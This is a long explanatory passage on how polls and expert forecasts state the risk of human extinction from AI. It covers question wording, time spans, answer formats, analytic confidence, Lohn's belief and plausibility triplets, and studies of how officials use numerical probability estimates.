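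YouGov ran a second poll in April 2023, with 1,000 adult citizens, and asked about likelihood and concern separately for nine possible causes of extinction. Sixty-two percent thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers don't dread it. For AI the two answers nearly matched, at 44 percent likely and 46 percent concerned. So the ambiguity Rethink Priorities complained of is real, but it had little effect on the total for AI that year.

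Rethink Priorities measured worry separately by asking its 2,444 respondents how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all, and that fewer than 10 percent worried a lot. A headline about terrified Americans should be based on a question of this kind. The answers may well be different now, after three years of much more capable AI and the events of 2026.

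People also tend to say they are concerned about whatever danger a pollster names. In the second YouGov poll, a quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. Before the questionnaire mentioned any cause, 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general. Later, 46 percent were concerned that AI would bring it about and 66 percent that nuclear weapons would. The general figure should have been at least as high as the others, since anyone worried about extinction by nuclear weapons is worried about extinction. AI researchers as a group showed the same pattern in 2022, when their median answer was higher for the narrower question about losing control of AI than for the broader one.

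Poll respondents can agree with statements that are hard to reconcile. In a YouGov poll for Yahoo in late 2025, Android Central reports, 53 percent called it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", and 63 percent that AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. But 61 percent also thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24 percent must have called both of the last two statements likely. According to the article's web address, most Americans think AI "will destroy humanity one day", which presents an answer of "somewhat likely" as a prediction.

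Wording doesn't always matter this much. YouGov's first poll asked about a pause in AI development, and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", just before the question on extinction. Critics thought this might have frightened people. The second poll moved the pause question to the end and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. In both polls, 46 percent were concerned.

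### How soon

Most of these questions have no deadline, so respondents may be thinking of anything from the next five years to the next five thousand. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50. YouGov's 44 percent, from the same month, came from a question with no time limit. Some of the difference between 22 and 44 may come from the samples and the answer options ("moderately likely" against "somewhat likely"), but the two Rethink Priorities figures differ only in the time span.

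When YouGov asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 18 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade and 51 percent within a millennium.

A poll's answer options and time span can together determine whether a person is counted in its headline figure. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, with most of that risk coming after 2040. In Rethink Priorities' poll, she might have answered "slightly likely" for the next 50 years and "not at all likely" for the next 10, which would leave her out of both published figures. In Public First's poll, she might have chosen "moderate risk" and been counted in the 63 percent.

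| Poll | Subject of the question | Time span | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | concern that AI will end the human race | not stated | 46% concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | likelihood of extinction by AI | 10 years | 9% at least moderately likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | likelihood of extinction by AI | 50 years | 22% at least moderately likely |
| Yahoo and YouGov, late 2025 | likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | not stated | 53% likely |
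| Jain, May to June 2026 | likelihood of extinction by AI | not stated | 27% likely |
| Public First, September 2026 | risk that AI destroys humanity | not stated | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | concern that AI could potentially threaten survival | not stated | 73% concerned |

The pollsters asked seven different questions, so the table can't show how much public opinion changed over time. In date order, the results show alarm rising, falling sharply and rising again, but some of that movement may come from differences between the questions.

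### The form of the answer

Polls on AI extinction give very different results depending on whether respondents rate each danger by itself or choose one from a list. In April 2023, 44 percent of YouGov's respondents rated AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. When Rethink Priorities asked people to choose the single most likely cause of extinction, an estimated 4 percent chose AI, against 42 percent for nuclear war. The results are compatible, because a person can think AI is dangerous and nuclear war more dangerous. But a campaigner could accurately quote the first figure and a sceptic the second.

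Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of "moderate", but the form of the number matters. People who answer in percentages mostly use whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1. Someone who thinks extinction by AI is about a one-in-a-million event must either type 0.0001, which few people will work out, or choose between 0 and 1. If they choose 1, the survey records a probability 10,000 times higher than they meant. If they are asked to complete "1 in ___", a million is as easy to write as ten. That format should therefore give lower estimates from people who think the risk is tiny, and make little difference to those who think it is 10 percent or more. However, some people will get the scale backwards, because a larger number means a smaller risk.

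Fixed answer ranges create a similar floor. A survey at Harvard in March 2026 offered seven ranges, the lowest being "Under 5%". The researchers recorded every answer in that range as 2.5 percent, whether the respondent meant 4 percent or one in a billion.

### Fifty-fifty

An answer of 50 percent is ambiguous. It can mean that the person has weighed the evidence and finds both outcomes equally likely, or just that "it might happen or it might not", which is how people use "fifty-fifty" in conversation. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued that many people who answer 50 mean that they don't know. Mandel and Irwin suspected the same of the readers who answered 50 in their experiment.

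These answers can badly distort an average. Suppose 70 people out of a hundred put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, and the other 30 have no idea and write 50. The average is 15.7 percent, which none of them believes. The median is 1 percent, which is one reason to prefer medians here. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, answers to the question about AI advances in general had a median of 5 percent and an average of 16.2 percent. A minority of high answers pulled the average up, but some of those answers surely reflected considered opinions.

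The Harvard survey shows how hard it is to tell the two meanings apart. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at the university. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, chaired the discussion and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

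Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies develop AI "largely unimpeded by external intervention". The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. The researchers report this as a rise from 50 to 70 percent.

Some of the people who chose the middle range, labelled "roughly a coin flip", may have been unsure what to think. Before the talk, only 17 percent of the audience were very or completely confident in their answers. People who said they had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Sixty percent of them raised their estimates, none lowered them, and their confidence also rose. They may have had no opinion before the talk and then adopted the speaker's.

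Some evidence also goes against this reading. If newcomers had answered 50 out of ignorance, better-informed people should have given noticeably different answers before the talk, but the researchers found no significant link between familiarity and the first estimate. They don't report whether people in the middle range were the least confident, which would be the most direct test.

The 20-point rise in the median also makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median rose much more because it is the middle person's answer, and the ranges people could choose from were 20 points apart.

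Neither figure represents the views of Harvard or the public, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on whether AI will kill everyone. Before it began, 93 percent of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates surveyed two years earlier had agreed with the same statement. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this self-selection, and the possibility that people felt some pressure to give higher estimates after hearing the talk. The condition also matters, because an attendee who put the risk at 70 percent if nobody intervenes may think the actual risk is much lower if she expects governments to intervene.

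### What polls track well

Polls are much better at showing change, provided the pollster keeps asking the same question. Any odd wording then affects every round about equally, so its effect largely cancels out when rounds are compared. Such series are rare for AI, and Our World in Data, which compiles long-run statistics, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI are snapshots.

The Pew Research Center (2026) has one of the longest series of polls. It asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. In the three surveys since then, the last in June 2026, it was 51, 50 and 52 percent. (A 2021 figure of 37 percent comes from a slightly different wording.) On this question at least,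 American opinion shifted in the months after ChatGPT appeared and then barely moved for three years.

Answers to other repeated questions did change. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had become less favorable, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement. When Quinnipiac repeated its question in late September, after the warnings from Anthropic's researchers, the figure was 53 percent. The warnings may have made people more worried about extinction, but they don't seem to have changed what people expect from AI day to day.

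Repeating a question can also show a change within one group that the overall figure would hide. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 percent of liberals in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026. Among conservatives it stayed almost the same, at 45 and then 44 percent.

The size of the apparent political gap still depends on the question. In Public First's poll, 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity, and equal shares of both groups thought it almost certain. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans call AI's risks "very serious." That question covers every kind of risk, including lost jobs,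 and the percentages count only the strongest answer.

Agreement between differently worded polls is also fairly good evidence of public opinion. Several pollsters asked about the pace of AI development in September and October 2026. In an AP-NORC poll, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64 percent thought it too fast. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. In Public First's poll, 48 percent preferred a pause and 31 percent preferred to continue. The exact share varies with the wording, but in all three polls more people wanted AI to slow down than wanted it to carry on as before. None of the polls asked people how probable they thought extinction was, but a legislator can rely on this result without knowing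 that.

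## How likely and how sure: two uncertainties in one number

Experts' estimates can be as ambiguous as a poll respondent's "fifty-fifty". An insurer who has counted 1,000 crashes among 10,000 young drivers puts the next young driver's chance of a crash at 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton's range for the chance of an AI takeover also starts at 10 percent, but he calls such figures gut feelings. A reader can't tell from the percentage alone how good the evidence behind it is. Intelligence analysts call the quality of that evidence analytic confidence.

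The difference shows when new evidence arrives. Suppose 20 of another 100 young drivers crash. The insurer now has 1,020 crashes among 10,100 drivers, so its estimate rises only slightly, to 10.1 percent. Now imagine a forecaster who guessed 10 percent without any records, and whose guess deserves about as much weight as ten observed drivers, one of whom crashed. With the same 100 drivers added, she has 21 crashes in 110, and her estimate rises to 19 percent.

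Readers easily mistake a guessed percentage for a measured one, because most percentages they see come from data. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that this habit makes people trust numerical statements of risk more than verbal ones. Other readers make the opposite mistake and dismiss well-supported estimates along with the guesses. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, mention climate sceptics who conclude from the lack of a single agreed model that climate projections are too unreliable to act on, even though those projections come from detailed simulations.

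### What "confidence" can mean

Standard decision theory treats a solid 10 percent estimate and a shaky one the same for a bet that someone has to place today, and most theorists regard a preference for known odds as a mistake. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser argue that officials still need to know how confident analysts are in an estimate. They think confidence covers three things: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate would change if analysts kept working on it.

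A claim can be almost certain and still have little evidence behind it. In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush that a suspected reactor at al-Kibar in Syria was of course part of a weapons programme. But his analysts had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so he could offer that judgement only with low confidence. Bush's policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and he decided not to strike.

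The reasons people give different estimates can be informative, and averaging the estimates hides those reasons. During the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that he was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at 95 percent. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60 percent. When President Obama asked why they differed, Morell explained that counterterrorism officials trusted their methods after a run of successes, while his work on Iraq's supposed weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

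Obama had first heard about the compound in autumn 2010 and asked for more information. By spring 2011 the agencies had run out of ways to get it, and the occupants might leave at any time. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the only major uncertainty that had changed was how much more anyone could hope to learn, and this decided the matter.

Friedman and Zeckhauser observe that people have to speculate about questions such as whether the United States and China will go to war by 2030, yet further study probably won't change their answers in time to matter. The same may be true of estimates of AI catastrophe. An official who hears "low confidence" and decides to wait for better evidence should ask whether any is likely to arrive in time.

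### Two scales side by side

Intelligence agencies and the IPCC both tell their authors to state confidence separately from likelihood, but the authors often mix the two. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (2012), Friedman and Zeckhauser examined the 2007 American intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. In the estimate's introduction, "high confidence" refers to the quality of the information, but in the key judgements the analysts used "confidence" 19 times to convey how probable a statement was. They never gave both a likelihood and a confidence level for the same statement. They had "moderate confidence" that Iran had not restarted its weapons programme by mid-2007, and a reader couldn't tell whether this meant a 20 percent or a 60 percent chance that Iran was pursuing a bomb.

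The IPCC rates confidence from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how far experts agree. Where confidence is high, it may add a likelihood phrase such as "very likely". *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment* describes persistent confusion among authors and readers about how the two scales relate. Even specialists merge the two. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high*, which urges the IPCC to use the phrase "more likely than not" routinely, treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to it. That reading is natural when the claim contains no probability, since someone with medium confidence that a glacier is shrinking presumably thinks it probably is. It fails when the claim is itself a probability. A panel could have medium confidence that the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and that wouldn't mean a catastrophe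 is more likely than not.

AI companies can blur the scales too, as Anthropic did with its single rating of "low" in August 2026.

### Whether readers can keep them apart

Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, asked people to read analysts' judgements about three overseas military operations, estimate the probabilities and say whether they would approve or delay each operation. She tested four formats on 275 people and then ran a second experiment with 796. Putting a numerical range in the text, or supplying a table of phrases and ranges, helped people understand the likelihood, but neither helped them interpret the analysts' confidence. They didn't correctly widen their ranges when analysts were less confident, and their decisions didn't properly reflect the confidence levels either.

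Friedman and Zeckhauser got more encouraging results from 223 officers and officials at the National War College in Washington. In one scenario, analysts put the chance that rebels were holding hostages in a compound at either 60 or 75 percent. The researchers also varied three short statements about whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could change their assessment.

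All three statements affected the officials' judgements in sensible ways. Officials rated their willingness to delay on a seven-point scale. When more investigation could change the assessment, they averaged 5.2 to 5.3, whether the analysts agreed or disagreed. When it probably wouldn't, they averaged 5.0 if the analysts disagreed and 4.3 if they agreed. Ordinary people could make the distinctions too. When a thousand online volunteers made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three senses, they gave all three the same rating only 17 percent of the time.

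The studies differed in wording as well as participants. Duke's readers mostly saw a label such as "low confidence", while the War College officials read a sentence explaining what the analysts lacked. Duke's third experiment, with 510 people, suggests that the explanation matters. When she told readers where the analyst's uncertainty came from, their approval of the operation matched the confidence level better.

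### Lohn's die

In his brief on AI risk, Lohn proposes that experts put numbers on their ignorance. He starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. He asks three questions about the next roll:

- **How strongly does the evidence support a star?** One side in six certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6, or 17 percent. Lohn calls this *belief*.
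- **How likely is a star?** One of the three visible sides has a star, so if the hidden sides are similar, the answer is 1/3. This is the *probability*.
- **How much room does the evidence leave for a star?** Two sides are certainly blank, which leaves 4/6, or 67 percent. This is the *plausibility*.

The gap between 17 and 67 percent comes from the three unseen sides. You can believe in a star to degree 1/6 without believing to degree 5/6 that there won't be one, because you don't know what is on half of the die.

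Experts could describe an AI catastrophe in the same way, with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, plausibility is C + I, and Lohn calculates the probability from the evidence alone:

> probability = C / (C + N)

The triplets [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give 0.25, since 0.25 ÷ 1 and 0.001 ÷ 0.004 are the same. The forecaster behind [0.25, 0.75, 0] claims to know everything relevant and finds a one-in-four chance. The other knows almost nothing, and the little evidence she has leans three to one against catastrophe. Lohn's last column would be the same for both if they gave only a percentage:

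| Triplet [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 67% | 33% |
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The triplets could also show what people disagree about. Lohn points out that a sceptic with [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] have probabilities of 0.1 and 25 percent, the medians of the two groups from 2023, but see equally little evidence for catastrophe. They differ because the sceptic sees much more evidence against it and the expert is much more uncertain. Nobody asked the groups for triplets, so this is only a mathematical possibility, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons point to different levels of belief.

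He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

### Where the proposal strains

The formula for probability leaves out ignorance, which produces odd results when ignorance is large. If the forecaster with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] finds another thousandth of evidence for catastrophe, her probability rises from 25 to 40 percent. Someone with [0.25, 0, 0.75], who has some evidence for catastrophe and none against, gets a probability of 100 percent. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance works like an even prior, a starting assumption of fifty-fifty. But splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give the forecaster about 50 percent instead of 25, and the die 42 percent instead of 33.

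Combining experts' estimates is harder still. Suppose one expert has a 15 percent belief in catastrophe and another has 20 percent, based on separate evidence. If both leave the rest of their belief unassigned because they don't know, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32 percent. If both instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and contradict each other on the remaining 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the contradictions and rescales what is left, so belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance, so belief is 3 percent and plausibility is 32 percent.

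Larger panels make this worse. Suppose ten experts each say 15 percent, and an analyst combines their answers using Dempster's rule. If the experts mean that they don't know how to assign the other 85 percent, their combined belief is 80 percent. If they mean that there is an 85 percent chance the event won't happen, it is about 3 in 100 million. An analyst who has only the ten percentages must guess which they meant.

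Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist whose criticism Lohn cites, pointed out that Dempster's rule can treat an outcome as certain even when every expert thinks it very unlikely. Suppose one expert is 99 percent certain that AI will go well, another is 99 percent certain of extinction, and each gives the remaining 1 percent to a limited disaster. The rule makes the limited disaster certain because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible.

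These rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers mostly read the same papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging whose result falls between the experts' own figures. He admits that no rule is always right and calls the disagreement among rules an important shortcoming.

Policymakers may also misread the word "plausibility". Lohn counts its familiarity as an advantage, but in ordinary English a plausible story is one you are inclined to believe. In his sense, an event about which nobody knows anything is 100 percent plausible. A headline saying that extinction is "99.7 percent plausible" would accurately describe the third row of the table, but most readers would take it as a prediction. Like "cannot be ruled out", the figure mainly reflects a lack of evidence against something. Lohn expects some alarmingly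 large numbers and thinks they may motivate more aggressive policy. He knows of no one who has tried the method on AI risk. His two extra questions still look useful because experts can answer them in sentences, which seemed to help readers in the confidence experiments.

### The case against using the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, would rather policymakers stopped relying on extinction probabilities. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to giving unique events a probability in principle. Their argument goes roughly like this:

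1. A government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, has costs for everyone who would have used them.
2. Counting past cases can't justify an extinction probability, because nothing similar has happened. The extinction of animal species tells us little about whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.
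3. Theory can't justify it either. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but nobody has a comparable model of technology and politics.
4. That leaves personal judgement, and the judgements differ enormously.
5. A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster is any good at this one.
6. The estimates are probably too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to work on it, and in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment.
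7. Officials who multiply even a 1 percent chance by billions of deaths will find drastic measures justified, so mistakes would be very costly.

The evidence that judgements differ is solid. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.25 percent or less and another quarter at 12 percent or more, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Among the superforecasters, a quarter were at or near zero and a quarter at 1 percent or above. Readers who see only the medians, 3 percent for the experts and 0.38 percent for the superforecasters, miss that the disagreement within each group is larger than the one between them.

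Narayanan and Kapoor support their point about track records with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with a standard scoring method would take something like a hundred million forecasts if the forecasters answered different questions, or roughly 100,000 if they answered the same ones. Nobody has a record of even 100,000 forecasts.

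The claim that estimates run too high is weaker. They concede that there are also reasons the estimates could be too low, but set these aside because whoever wants to restrict freedom should carry the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Defenders of forecasting reply that officials who refuse to name a probability still act on one. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 billion and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that officials value as a $100 trillion loss. It is worth the money if the risk is above 0.1 percent. Officials who reject it as too expensive are behaving as if the risk were lower, and a stated figure would at least let others challenge them. (They could also reject it because they think it illegitimate, in which case no figure follows.)

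Another reply is that verbal claims about risk are forecasts too. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. The second claim compares two probabilities without giving either. A commenter on their essay suggested that anyone who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would raise it, and asked whether Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies would still help if the risk was high.

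Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic, which puts their own cutoff near 0.015 percent. They tell the story to show that officials can't interpret such figures, but without the figure, nobody would have noticed how differently they and Khan use the word "optimist".

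Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against using a single percentage to justify a costly law. It is a much weaker reason to stop asking experts for estimates, especially as both want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence so that officials can judge them.

### What readers do with a range

An expert can admit uncertainty by giving a range, such as "between 1 and 20 percent". Experts often worry that this will make people trust them less, and the evidence is mixed. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification*, a review of experiments on risk, reports that people who saw a range tended to think the risk was higher than people who saw a single figure did. Many blamed the uncertainty on the experts' self-interest or incompetence.

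People seem to accept ranges more readily where they don't expect precision. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found that people trusted weather and climate forecasts more when they gave a range than when they gave a single number, according to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*. The same review describes an experiment by Karl Halvor Teigen in which people found a narrow estimate more believable than a wide one that contained it. When he asked others which estimate they were more sceptical about, they also chose the narrow one. So how a survey asks about trust can make ranges look better or worse.

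Similarly, Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation is fairly certain. The future of AI is very uncertain, so experts who give a wide range may lose little credibility with careful readers.

Readers don't treat all parts of a range equally. Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic found that people regarded the upper limit as the most reliable figure, and a study by Kip Viscusi supported this. Someone told "between 1 and 20 percent" may therefore remember 20. Political views can also affect how people read a range. Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues reported in 2017 that people tend to interpret a bare range in line with what they already believe, but do so less when they can see which values are more likely.

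Experts' own ranges also need caution. When Teigen and Magne Jørgensen asked software developers how long various tasks would take, the developers gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 90, 75 or 50 percent sure. Readers could also misread the 95 percent interval of 16.9 to 26.4 around the figure for dangerous capabilities in the Delphi survey of AI risks. Such an interval normally shows how far the panel's average might shift with a different sample of experts. It doesn't mean that anyone is 95 percent sure the risk lies within it.

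## What officials do with numerical estimates

Most people who misread forecasts in the experiments so far were students or members of the public. Officials who read estimates for a living might do better, but many of the people who brief them would rather not give them numbers. Some fear that an official will mistake "65 percent" for a calculation when it is only somebody's judgement. Others argue that analysts think about uncertainty in words, so asking them for a percentage is like making them write in a second language. Sherman Kent's colleagues raised both objections in the 1950s, and the American military tested numerical estimates in practice in 1976.

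### The Pentagon's trial of percentages

The trial of numerical estimates in defense intelligence reports began with complaints from readers. In 1974 a Defense Department official wrote that people who used the reports had "an uneasy feeling about many of the unqualified conclusions" in them. They knew that the analysts couldn't be certain, but the reports didn't show where the analysts were unsure. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio 2014) traces the trial mainly to Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who disliked phrases such as "it is believed". Samuel Wilson, who became director of the Defense Intelligence Agency in May 1976, recalled thinking that if "the weatherman could use numbers", his analysts could do better too.

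From January 1976 the agency printed percentages beside the judgements in some of its reports, along with a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, from A (high) to C (low). A mark of 70 percent and C meant that the analyst thought the judgement was probably right but had little confidence in the sources.

At the end of the trial the agency surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, and few liked the letters. In July the agency began putting a percentage on every major judgement in its daily notices and dropped the letters, which had been the only separate sign of how good the evidence was.

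The readers said that the percentages increased their confidence in the agency's judgement and made briefings more credible. That confidence could be an illusion, since a percentage adds nothing to the evidence, but it is also reasonable to trust analysts more when they admit how much doubt they have. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because only one reader in six replied and it didn't check what readers did with the reports.

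The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably a couple of years longer. Marchio thinks it faded mostly because Ellsworth, Wilson and others who had pushed for it left. Many readers had also been content with words. A 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence found little demand for numbers, although a group of Pentagon readers praised the numbers the following year. Several analysts had worried that a percentage would make a "hunch" look precise. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the notices, blamed a lack of training and the agency's failure to track which judgements turned out right.

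### Do numbers make officials bolder?

By January 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency had turned against its own experiment with numerical estimates, and its guidance stated that it did "not condone the use of probability percentages" to express likelihood. That August, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested the objections directly. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), they first predicted that if numbers give officials a false sense of rigour, officials who see them should be more willing to back a risky action, or should react more strongly to good and bad odds alike. These officials should also be less willing to wait for more information.

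The researchers recruited 208 students at the National War College and 199 at Air University, where the American military trains officers for senior posts. Most were lieutenant colonels, colonels or their naval equivalents, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from the State Department, intelligence agencies and similar organizations. Another 1,458 people took the same survey online.

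The War College group read three hypothetical scenarios: a raid to free hostages held by ISIS in Syria, a drone strike, and aid to local forces fighting an insurgency. Some officials, chosen at random, read the odds in words and the others read them as percentages, so "likely" in one version was "65 percent" in the other. The researchers also varied whether the odds were good, middling or poor. Officials then rated their support for acting, and for waiting until they knew more, on scales from 1 to 7.

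The Air University group read only the hostage scenario with middling odds. Their average support for the raid was 5.33 with odds in words and 4.52 with odds in numbers, while their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. At the War College, numbers lowered support for acting across the three scenarios by only 0.1, which could easily be chance. Numbers also raised willingness to wait there, by about 0.3 points according to an earlier version of the paper, *It Matters Whether Probabilities are Expressed in Numbers Versus Words* (2016). Among online participants, support for acting fell by 0.45. So the officials showed no sign of the feared rush to action, and one group became clearly more cautious.

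The caution was concentrated in one place. In the hostage scenario with middling odds, support fell by between 0.8 and 1 point in all three groups. The wording suggests a reason, although the researchers didn't test it. Officials who read words learned that the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound and that, if they were, special forces were "very likely" to bring them out alive. That sounds like a good plan. Officials who read numbers saw 65 percent and 80 percent, and could multiply them:

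> 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52

The raid had about an even chance of rescuing the hostages, and if it failed, ISIS would almost certainly kill them. Officials cannot multiply words like "likely" and "very likely" to get a combined probability.

Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the numbers made officials think harder or just made them reluctant to act. Officials who saw numbers were no less confident in their choices, which counts against the idea that the figures confused them. More caution is not always better, because delay can also lead to deaths.

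Both versions of the scenarios also opened by telling officials that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment therefore shows that officials can handle a number that comes with a plain warning. Most published numbers, such as a "10 percent chance of extinction" in a headline, come without one.

### Do analysts do worse with numbers?

To test the second objection, which is about the people who produce estimates, the researchers gave the War College group and 1,561 online volunteers 35 questions. Thirty were factual, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would be dead or out of Syria within six months. Some participants answered in percentages, and others chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain".

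The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over many answers. The outcome counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. An answer of 75 percent scores (1 − 0.75)², or 0.0625, if the statement is true and 0.5625 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent every time earns 0.25.

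Officials who used numbers scored 14 percent worse than those who used words. The gap depends on how the researchers converted words into numbers for grading, but it was still 6 percent under the conversion that most favoured numbers. The main cause was overconfidence. Numerical estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 percent, compared with 19 for verbal estimates.

Choosing from a list of phrases may keep people from giving extreme estimates. An analyst who is nearly sure of something but wants to leave room for doubt might write 95 percent if she can use a number. With the list, she might avoid "almost certain" because it seems to leave no doubt, and pick "very likely", which stands for a probability nearer 80 percent.

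The objection has some truth in it, but the gap between words and numbers came mostly from the officials who were worst at the task. Among the better half, the researchers found no clear difference. Skilled forecasters lose accuracy when they have to use words. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the categories that common probability phrases cover. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate, so the forecasters' finer distinctions contained information.

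### Ninety percent sure

Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) examines how good officials' probability estimates are. It reports 63,130 judgements by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, collected at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023. About three-quarters of the officials were serving officers and the rest were civilians. Each official estimated the chances that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

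| Chance the officials gave | Share of those statements that were true |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 80% | 55% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 95% | 62% |

In a well-calibrated group, the probabilities people give match how often the events happen. When officials gave 0 or 100 percent, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Volunteers in the forecasting tournament did much better. Events they gave a 95 percent chance happened about 85 percent of the time. Officials who answered in words were overconfident too, and 32 percent of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

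The officials' average Brier score was 0.28, and 68 percent of them would have scored better by answering "50 percent" for every statement. The statements they thought more likely were true more often, so they did have relevant knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its benefit.

These were quick survey answers, and Friedman presents them as a measure of officials' intuitions. Careful written work can look quite different. When David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, they found the analysts had been too cautious. The survey is probably a better guide to how a busy minister reacts in a briefing than to the quality of a finished report.

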